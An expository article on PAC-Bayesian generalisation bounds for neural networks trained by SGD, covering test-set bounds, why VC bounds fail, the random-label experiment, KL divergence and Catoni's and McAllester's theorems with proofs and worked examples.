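# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent: assumptions, tightness and limits

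## Generalisation, SGD and what makes a bound informative

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on the error a learned predictor will make on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on its training data and on how far training moved from a probability distribution over predictors that was chosen before seeing those data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the use of distributions over predictors, although the theorem does not require Bayes' rule. David McAllester proved the first such bounds at the end of the 1990s. Interest grew sharply after 2017, when one of them gave a meaningful guarantee for a neural network with many more adjustable parameters than training examples, a kind of network on which older bounds had failed badly.

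### Risk, and the network that SGD returns

In a classification problem each example is a pair: an input $x$, such as an image, and its correct label $y$. A predictor $h$ maps inputs to labels, and a loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a new example from the data distribution $D$, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

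$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(h(x),y), \qquad \hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

We cannot compute $R(h)$ because $D$ is unknown. The difference $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ is the generalisation gap. A network that labels every training image correctly and gets 15% of new images wrong has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$. People often call all the adjustable numbers "the weights", biases included, and write them as one long vector $w$. Once the architecture is fixed, each value of $w$ gives a predictor.

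Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) looks for a good $w$. It starts from a random vector $w_0$, then repeatedly takes a small random batch $B$ of training examples (a minibatch) and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_w\,\tilde\ell(w_t;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tilde\ell$ is a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, which SGD can't minimise directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

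One network in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) is trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset. There are 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network has one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters. Its initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. Training lasts 20 epochs, or passes through the data, each taking 550 steps with minibatches of 100. The trained network misclassifies 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images. A second run on the same images would end at different weights, since the initial weights and minibatches are random.

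### What the guarantee means

Most generalisation bounds guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data, the true risk $R(h)$ is at most the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ plus a term that one can calculate. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives as a typical result that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 99% describes the procedure, because the trained network's true risk is a fixed number that either satisfies the limit or does not. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, the stated limit would be wrong in at most about one repetition in a hundred. Raising the confidence level usually loosens the bound only a little, because $\delta$ tends to enter only through $\ln(1/\delta)$. Going from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.0005$ raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6.

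A valid bound can still be uninformative. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a vacuous bound as one that exceeds the largest possible value of the loss, such as a bound of 300% on a classifier's error rate. Dziugaite and Roy came across bounds that were below 100% but above 50%, the error rate of guessing between two classes, and called them nonvacuous but trivial. It makes sense to count both kinds as vacuous, since neither improves on what we knew without data. A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network generalises badly.

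A bound is tight if it is close to the true risk. Since the true risk is unknown, in practice the bound is compared with the error on held-out data, which can also be used to compute a bound on the true risk.

### The test-set bound as a yardstick

Suppose a trained network $h$ is tested on $m$ examples that played no part in training. It misclassifies each example independently with probability $R(h)$, so the number of errors $k$ follows a binomial distribution. The test-set bound inverts this distribution. Its upper limit on $R(h)$ is the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability at least $\delta$.

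Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for any classifier whose true error is not too small the limit fails in exactly a fraction $\delta$ of draws. There are looser versions for people without a computer at hand. The best known is

$$R(h) \le \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The 600-unit network above misclassified about 180 of 10,000 test images (1.8%). Dziugaite and Roy used a bound based on Chernoff's inequality, which is somewhat looser than the exact binomial, and reported upper limits only 0.5 percentage points above the observed errors. That puts the network's true risk below roughly 2.3%. At $\delta=0.01$, the exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 2.1%, and the square-root formula gives 3.3%. The square-root formula is looser because it ignores how little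 the error count varies when errors are rare.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that, on small datasets, PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with the Chernoff test-set bound but not with the exact binomial one, even when both the PAC-Bayes bound and the learning algorithm were optimised for the type of task.

The test-set bound requires independent examples and a classifier that is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. If a team tries fifty networks on the same test images and reports the best, the guarantee no longer applies. Holding back labelled examples for testing also leaves fewer for training.

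### Uniform convergence, and why counting parameters fails

The square-root formula can't be applied directly to the training data because it holds for a predictor chosen in advance, and SGD chose $h$ using those data. A predictor picked because it did well on a sample tends to have a lower error on that sample than on new data.

The classical solution is to bound the gap between empirical and true risk for every predictor that SGD might have chosen. A class of predictors has the uniform convergence property if, given enough data, this gap is small for all its members at once, whatever the data distribution. The guarantee then holds however the algorithm chooses a predictor from the class.

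For a finite class the argument takes two lines, and Alquier gives it in full. For a single predictor, the probability that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. For $M$ predictors, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most the sum, $Me^{-2ns^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

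$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\ln M$ accounts for the choice among $M$ candidates, and for a neural network it is so large that the bound is uninformative. If a computer stores each of the 471,000 parameters in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32\times 471{,}000}$ different networks, and $\ln M$ is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training images, the square root is about 9.7, so the theorem limits the error rate only to about 970%, although no error rate can exceed 100%.

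That count is crude, since many settings of the weights label the data identically. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure and also applies to infinite classes. A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For two-label problems, a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee weakens as the dimension grows relative to $n$.

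A model class with few parameters can have a large VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recall the standard example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For ReLU networks, though, parameter count and VC dimension are closely linked. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers is at most of order $WL\log W$, and built networks that come close to this limit.

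A network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. As Dziugaite and Roy point out, a bound based on it therefore needs at least as many training examples as parameters before it drops below 100% error. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a fully connected first layer of just 72 hidden units has $784\times 72 = 56{,}448$ weights, already more than the 55,000 training images. The 600-unit network had a test error of 1.8%, but the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million.

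### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment that made it hard to hope that the count overstates the problem. A network may be able to represent a vast number of functions, but if SGD only ever reached a small, simple subset of them, a bound on that subset might be enough.

They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. With the same settings, SGD fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though they had no relationship to the images, and training took only a small factor longer. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and image augmentation switched off.

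| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy on average. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

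The architecture, the algorithm and the number of examples are identical in the two runs, so any bound on the gap that depends only on these must give the same number for both. The actual gap in the random-label run is about 90 points, so a bound large enough to be correct there is uninformative for the run with true labels. VC dimension therefore cannot explain why the network trained on true labels generalises. Neither can uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much the trained predictor changes when one training example changes, because it also ignores the labels.

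Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, does not fully explain why these networks generalise. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised nearly as well without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is a little over 100,000 weights, far fewer than in any network in the table.

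None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a guarantee covering every possible data distribution requires a class of low capacity, and that a network outside the theorems' conditions may still do well on the distributions that arise in practice. They also credit Neyshabur and colleagues with an earlier observation of the puzzle, in which test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training set.

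Ten years after the original experiment, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different initialisations on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, their accuracy was near chance, and they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, whereas networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, studied memorisation in language models by training GPT-style models on purely random sequences, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

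A useful bound must therefore contain a quantity that differs between true and random labels. One candidate is the size of the learned weights, which a large family of norm-based bounds uses. When Dziugaite and Roy evaluated one such bound during ordinary SGD training on MNIST, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the distance between two distributions over the weights.

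### KL divergence

Call the distribution chosen before seeing the data the prior $P$, and the one chosen afterwards the posterior $Q$. If they have densities $p$ and $q$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \int q(w)\,\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ and $P$ coincide. It is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $P$ gives zero. For a finite class, the integral becomes a sum. If $P$ is uniform over $M$ predictors and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, the same term that appears in the finite-class bound. With the same $P$, the divergence is smaller when $Q$ is more spread out.

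For neural networks $P$ and $Q$ are usually Gaussian. Take a single weight, with prior mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and posterior mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$. The logarithm of the ratio of densities is

$$\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} = \frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} - \frac{(w-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(w-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

Now average over $w$ drawn from $Q$. The mean of $(w-\mu_1)^2$ is $\sigma_1^2$, and the mean of $(w-\mu_0)^2$ is $\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$, so

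$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1\right).$$

With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 and a posterior of mean 1 and variance 0.25, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is $\frac12(1.386+1+0.25-1)\approx 0.82$ nats. Exchanging the two distributions gives about 2.81, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. As the posterior variance shrinks towards zero, the logarithm goes to infinity, so a posterior that puts all its probability on one value of the weight has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior. This is why these bounds apply most naturally to a stochastic network, which draws its weights afresh from $Q$ for each prediction.

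When the weights are independent under both the prior and the posterior, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each weight, as *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) notes. Small divergences per weight can therefore produce a large total, which is divided by the number of training examples in the PAC-Bayes bound. If prior and posterior have the same variance, moving a weight's mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 nats. Doing that to all 471,000 parameters of the MNIST network adds about 235,000 nats, more than four per training image. Moving each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation adds about 2,400 nats in total.

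## The PAC-Bayes theorem in McAllester's and Catoni's forms

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average true risk of a stochastic network, $\mathbb{E}_Q R = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}R(w)$. We can estimate the corresponding average on the training data, $\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R$, by drawing weights from $Q$ many times and counting the training errors.

The easiest version to prove comes from the French statistician Olivier Catoni. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from $D$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Before seeing the data, choose a prior $P$, a number $\lambda>0$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every distribution $Q$ over the weights satisfies

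$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

We can compute the bound because its right-hand side depends only on the training set and on quantities we chose in advance. A large $\lambda$ reduces the weight on the KL divergence but increases the last term.

### The proof

Start with a single weight vector $w$, chosen without looking at the data. Hoeffding's lemma states that a random variable $U$ with values between 0 and 1 satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(\mathbb{E}U-U)}\le e^{t^2/8}$ for every number $t$. The right-hand side is what we would get from a Gaussian variable with variance 1/4, which is the largest variance a variable between 0 and 1 can have. Apply the lemma with $t=\lambda/n$ to the loss of $w$ on each training example. The examples are independent, so the $n$ expectations multiply:

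$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))} \le \left(e^{\lambda^2/(8n^2)}\right)^n = e^{\lambda^2/(8n)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over possible training sets. The exponential gives great weight to training sets on which $w$ looks much better than it is, and the inequality shows that such sets are rare.

This holds for each $w$ separately, so it still holds if we average over weights drawn from the prior. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the training set, we can take the two averages in either order:

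$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\, e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

If someone had chosen $P$ after seeing the training set, the exchange would not be allowed and the proof would stop here.

The expression in square brackets is one number for each training set. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random variable exceeds its mean by a factor of $1/\delta$ or more with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

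$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\, e^{\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))} \le \frac{1}{\delta}\,e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

So far $Q$ has not appeared. It enters through a change of measure, which turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$. Take any bounded function $h(w)$, and let $P_h$ be the prior reweighted by $e^{h}$, so that its density is $p(w)e^{h(w)}/\mathbb{E}_P e^h$. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

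$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \mathbb{E}_Q h + \ln\mathbb{E}_P e^h.$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q h \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P e^h,$$

with equality when $Q=P_h$. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Putting $h=\lambda(R-\hat R)$ and using the limit from Markov's inequality, we get

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_Q R-\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\right) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{\lambda^2}{8n},$$

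and dividing by $\lambda$ completes the proof. Alquier changes the measure before applying Markov's inequality and gets the same result.

The change-of-measure inequality holds for every distribution $Q$ on every training set, so the bound can fail only if the single number in the Markov step is too large. Otherwise, it holds for all $Q$ simultaneously. The finite-class argument instead adds up a separate failure probability for each predictor, which is impossible for a continuum of weight vectors.

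If we knew $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ in advance, the best choice would be $\lambda=\sqrt{8n(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))}$. The last two terms of the bound would then add up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a uniform prior over $M$ predictors and a posterior that picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$ whichever one it picks. We can therefore set $\lambda$ before seeing the data, and the theorem then reproduces the finite-class bound exactly. Usually the best $\lambda$ depends on the data, and choosing it after seeing them loosens the bound slightly.

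### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed $\lambda$, we can find the $Q$ that makes Catoni's bound as small as possible. Only two terms depend on $Q$, so the task is to minimise $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Setting $h=-\lambda\hat R$ in the identity for $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h)$ and rearranging gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|G_\lambda) - \ln\mathbb{E}_P e^{-\lambda\hat R}, \qquad g_\lambda(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{-\lambda\hat R(w)}}{\mathbb{E}_P e^{-\lambda\hat R}}.$$

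The last term doesn't depend on $Q$, so the minimiser is $Q=G_\lambda$, where the divergence from $G_\lambda$ is zero. This distribution, with density $g_\lambda$, is the Gibbs posterior. It equals the prior at $\lambda=0$ and concentrates on the predictors with the lowest empirical risk as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda=100$, raising a predictor's empirical risk by one percentage point multiplies its weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

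The bound for the Gibbs posterior is low if the prior gives enough probability to predictors with low empirical risk. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) reports that, with high probability, the generalisation error of a single predictor drawn from $G_\lambda$ also falls as the prior volume of predictors with similar or smaller empirical error grows.

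For a large network, the normalising constant $\mathbb{E}_P e^{-\lambda\hat R}$ is infeasible to compute exactly because it is an average over all possible weight vectors. The alternatives are to sample from $G_\lambda$ with Monte Carlo methods or to minimise the bound over a simpler family of distributions, usually Gaussians. The theorem also covers the posterior chosen from the simpler family, but the bound is somewhat larger than the Gibbs posterior would give.

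### How a PAC-Bayes posterior differs from a Bayesian one

In Bayesian inference, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, as in the regression example in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019). The Gibbs posterior has the same form, with $e^{-\lambda\hat R}$ in place of the likelihood. The two coincide if $\lambda=n$ and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, because $e^{-n\hat R}$ is then the product of those probabilities over the training set. That loss is unbounded, so the theorem above does not cover it without further work. With the 0–1 loss, $e^{-\lambda\hat R}$ need not be the likelihood of any model.

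The theorem also doesn't require $Q$ to be a Gibbs posterior, and covers any other choice of $Q$ just as well.

A PAC-Bayes guarantee holds for any prior chosen without using the data, whereas a Bayesian posterior probability of 95% can be relied on only if the prior and likelihood are reasonable. A poor prior produces a large KL divergence and a loose PAC-Bayes bound, but the bound remains valid. This attracted McAllester, who wanted to put prior knowledge into a learning algorithm while keeping a guarantee for every data distribution.

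### An example with two predictors

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example small enough to work by hand. There are two predictors and $n=500$ training examples. The first predictor makes no errors on the training set, and the second gets half the examples wrong. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2. Take $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=100$. (They write the bound with $1/\lambda$ as the parameter, so their value is 0.01.)

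The Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior weight of the perfect predictor by $e^0=1$ and that of the other by $e^{-50}$, so practically all the probability goes to the perfect one. Its average empirical risk is zero to about twenty decimal places, and its KL divergence from the prior is $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats. The bound is

$$0 + \frac{0.693}{100} + \frac{\ln 20}{100} + \frac{100}{8\times 500} \approx 0.007+0.030+0.025 = 0.062.$$

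With 95% confidence, the true risk is at most 6.2%. The prior's average empirical risk was 25%, so learning has greatly improved the guarantee. Choosing between the two predictors adds only 0.7 percentage points to the bound.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues then replace the prior with one that puts all its probability on a single predictor with an empirical risk of 10%. The average risk under this prior is much lower than 25%, but the posterior must equal the prior, since giving any probability to another predictor would make the divergence infinite. The bound is $0.1+0.030+0.025=0.155$. The average risk under the prior is therefore a poor guide to how good the final bound can be. For a good bound, the prior must give some probability to predictors that do well.

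PAC-Bayes adds little when there are few candidates. The finite-class bound from the previous section, with $M=2$, gives nearly the same value, 6.1%. The two differ slightly because $\lambda=100$ is below the optimal value of about 121.

### The square-root bound and the binary KL bound

McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, proved a bound with no $\lambda$ to choose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

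$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \le \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

The extra terms $\frac52\ln n+8$ matter only when the KL divergence or the sample is small. In the two-predictor example, they raise the limit to 16.5%. For a large network with a divergence of thousands of nats, they hardly change the result.

A tighter bound measures the difference between empirical and true risk in another way. For two error rates $q$ and $p$, the binary KL divergence is

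$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a bound on it in 2001, and Andreas Maurer improved the logarithmic term in 2004. In Maurer's version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_Q R\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

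The upper bound on the true risk is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\|p)$ is at most the right-hand side. This value is found by numerical search.

The proof follows Catoni's, with $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))$ in place of $\lambda(R(w)-\hat R(w))$. Maurer showed that for any fixed predictor the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)}$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. The same bound holds after averaging over the prior, and Markov's inequality and the change of measure then bound the average of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))$ over $Q$. Because the binary KL divergence is convex, its value at the average risks is at most its average value, which gives the theorem.

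Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, turns this result into a square-root bound with better constants than McAllester's original:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q R\le\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight when error rates are close to 50% but much looser when they are close to zero. The resulting formula, like the square-root test-set bound, does not account for the smaller variance of the error count when errors are rare. At a true risk of 2%, that variance is about thirteen times smaller than at 50%. Catoni's linear bound has the same weakness because its derivation uses Hoeffding's lemma.

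The binary KL bound and the square-root form differ most at zero training error, where $\mathrm{kl}(0\|p)=-\ln(1-p)\ge p$. If $b$ is the right-hand side of the binary KL bound, the true risk is then at most $b$, whereas the square-root form gives $\sqrt{b/2}$. For $b=0.01$, these limits are 1% and 7.1%. For a fixed KL divergence, the first limit falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and the second in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Alquier stresses how much this matters for deep networks, which can usually classify their training data perfectly.

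Moving each posterior mean in the 600-unit MNIST network by a tenth of a prior standard deviation gives a divergence of 2,400 nats. The table shows the bounds that the two forms would give at this divergence for various average training errors, with $n=55{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. All figures are percentages.

| Average training error | Limit from the square-root form | Limit from the binary KL form |
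|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 39.8 | 39.0 |

In the two-predictor example, the binary KL bound lowers the limit from 6.2% to 1.5%.

### From Shawe-Taylor and Williamson to Catoni's monograph

In 1997 John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published "A PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator", which combined the PAC and Bayesian approaches. McAllester cited it a year later in *Some PAC-Bayesian theorems*, and in 1999 he published the square-root bound for arbitrary posteriors. Seeger's *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* applied McAllester's theorem to a family of Bayesian classifiers and obtained guarantees for any data distribution. Langford and Rich Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to small neural networks in the early 2000s.

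These were all empirical bounds, which we can calculate from the training data. Catoni, working in mathematical statistics, also proved the first PAC-Bayesian oracle bounds, which compare the true risk of the learned predictor with the lowest risk that any predictor in the class could achieve. An empirical bound of 12% doesn't show whether the method is poor or no predictor in the class could do better. An oracle bound does address this, although no one can evaluate it on real data because it contains unknown quantities.

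The linear bound at the start of this section goes back to a preprint that Catoni wrote a few years before his book. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, replaced it with a sharper one. Hoeffding's lemma approximates the distribution of a 0–1 loss, and Catoni found that it was both simpler and tighter to keep the exact expression. For any fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

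$$\mathbb{E}_Q R\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

The Gibbs posterior minimises this bound too. Catoni illustrates the gain with a single predictor, fixed in advance, that misclassifies 20% of 1,000 examples. At 99% confidence, the new formula bounds its true risk by 24.0%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 24.8%.

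The gain is larger at zero training error. We can then let $\lambda$ grow without limit, and the bound becomes $1-\exp\left(-(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/n\right)$. Without the KL term, this is exactly the binomial test-set bound for a predictor that makes no errors on $n$ held-out examples. For the two-predictor example, the limit is 0.74%, whereas a test-set bound from 500 held-out examples would be 0.60%, because the held-out examples were not used to choose the predictor.

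*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* shows that if we could choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data, with no correction to the bound, Catoni's 2007 bound would equal the binary KL bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. No other bound that the standard proof can produce would then be tighter on any one dataset. But the bound isn't valid for a $\lambda$ chosen this way. When $\lambda$ must be the same for all datasets, the binary KL bound can be lower on average, and the paper reports a numerical case where it was. Langford asked in 2002 whether the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term could be removed altogether, and the question is still open. For a network with $n=55{,}000$, the term is about 6 nats, which is negligible next to a divergence of 2,400.

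Catoni gave his monograph the subtitle "The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning". In statistical mechanics, a system with many particles is more likely to be in a state of low energy than in one of high energy, and the preference becomes stronger as the temperature falls. The Gibbs posterior has the same mathematical form, with empirical risk as the energy and $\lambda$ as the inverse of the temperature. The minimum of $\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$ is

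$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P e^{-\lambda\hat R},$$

which corresponds to the free energy. At a high temperature the posterior stays spread out, close to the prior. At a low temperature it settles on the predictors that fit the data best, and the KL divergence rises. The analogy adds no assumptions, but it lets one borrow methods that physicists developed for systems with very many degrees of freedom.

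The monograph's other main contribution is localisation, a way to improve the prior. A broad prior puts most of its probability on bad predictors, which increases the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. For the average bound, the ideal prior would be the mean of the posteriors from all possible training sets. The average KL divergence would then equal the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights. We can't compute this prior, because we don't know $D$.

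Catoni's substitute is the original prior reweighted by $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the true risk and $\beta$ is a second inverse temperature. This prior is also unknown, but it is valid because it depends on the data distribution and not on the training set. Catoni showed that the divergence from it is, up to extra terms, at most the divergence from the original prior reweighted by $e^{-\beta\hat R}$, which can be computed from the training data alone.

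The effect is clearest for the Gibbs posterior with $\lambda=\beta$, where the computable divergence is zero. On average over training sets, for $\lambda<n/2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{G_\lambda}R\le\frac{1}{1-2\lambda/n}\;\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{G_\lambda}\hat R.$$

The KL divergence no longer appears in the bound. With $\lambda=n/10$, the average true risk is at most 1.25 times the average empirical risk. Without localisation, the factor in Catoni's bound is about 1.05, but the bound also includes the KL term. Localisation therefore helps when the divergence is large compared with the increase in the factor. The localised bound may still be high at a moderate $\lambda$, because the Gibbs posterior may have a high empirical risk.

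When the prior puts its probability on a countable set of points and the posterior picks one of them, a union bound gives the same result as a PAC-Bayes bound. Catoni conceded this to some statisticians who had argued that a union bound over a suitable list of predictors could achieve everything PAC-Bayes bounds do, but he replied that localised bounds would be hard to get that way. He also advised practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, since the elaborate ones have larger constants and are better only when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the model. When Alquier wrote his tutorial in 2021, he knew of no application of Catoni's localisation to neural networks.

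### Applying the theorem to SGD

The theorem holds for every $Q$ at once, so it doesn't matter how we choose $Q$. If SGD starts at $w_0$ and finishes at $w_T$, we can take $Q$ to be a Gaussian centred on $w_T$ and $P$ a Gaussian centred on $w_0$. This choice of $P$ is valid because the random initial weights do not depend on the training data. We then need only the average training error of networks drawn from $Q$ and the KL divergence, for which there is a formula. The step size, number of epochs and minibatch order don't appear in the bound, and we don't need to prove that SGD converges or know which weight vectors it might have reached. The same calculation would work for a different optimiser, or for weights adjusted by hand after training.

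Because the theorem holds for every $Q$, regardless of how it was found, it doesn't predict that SGD will find weights for which the bound is small. It also gives no reason to prefer SGD to another algorithm that reaches the same weights. A small bound is a result about a particular $Q$ on a particular dataset, and it doesn't explain why SGD led there.

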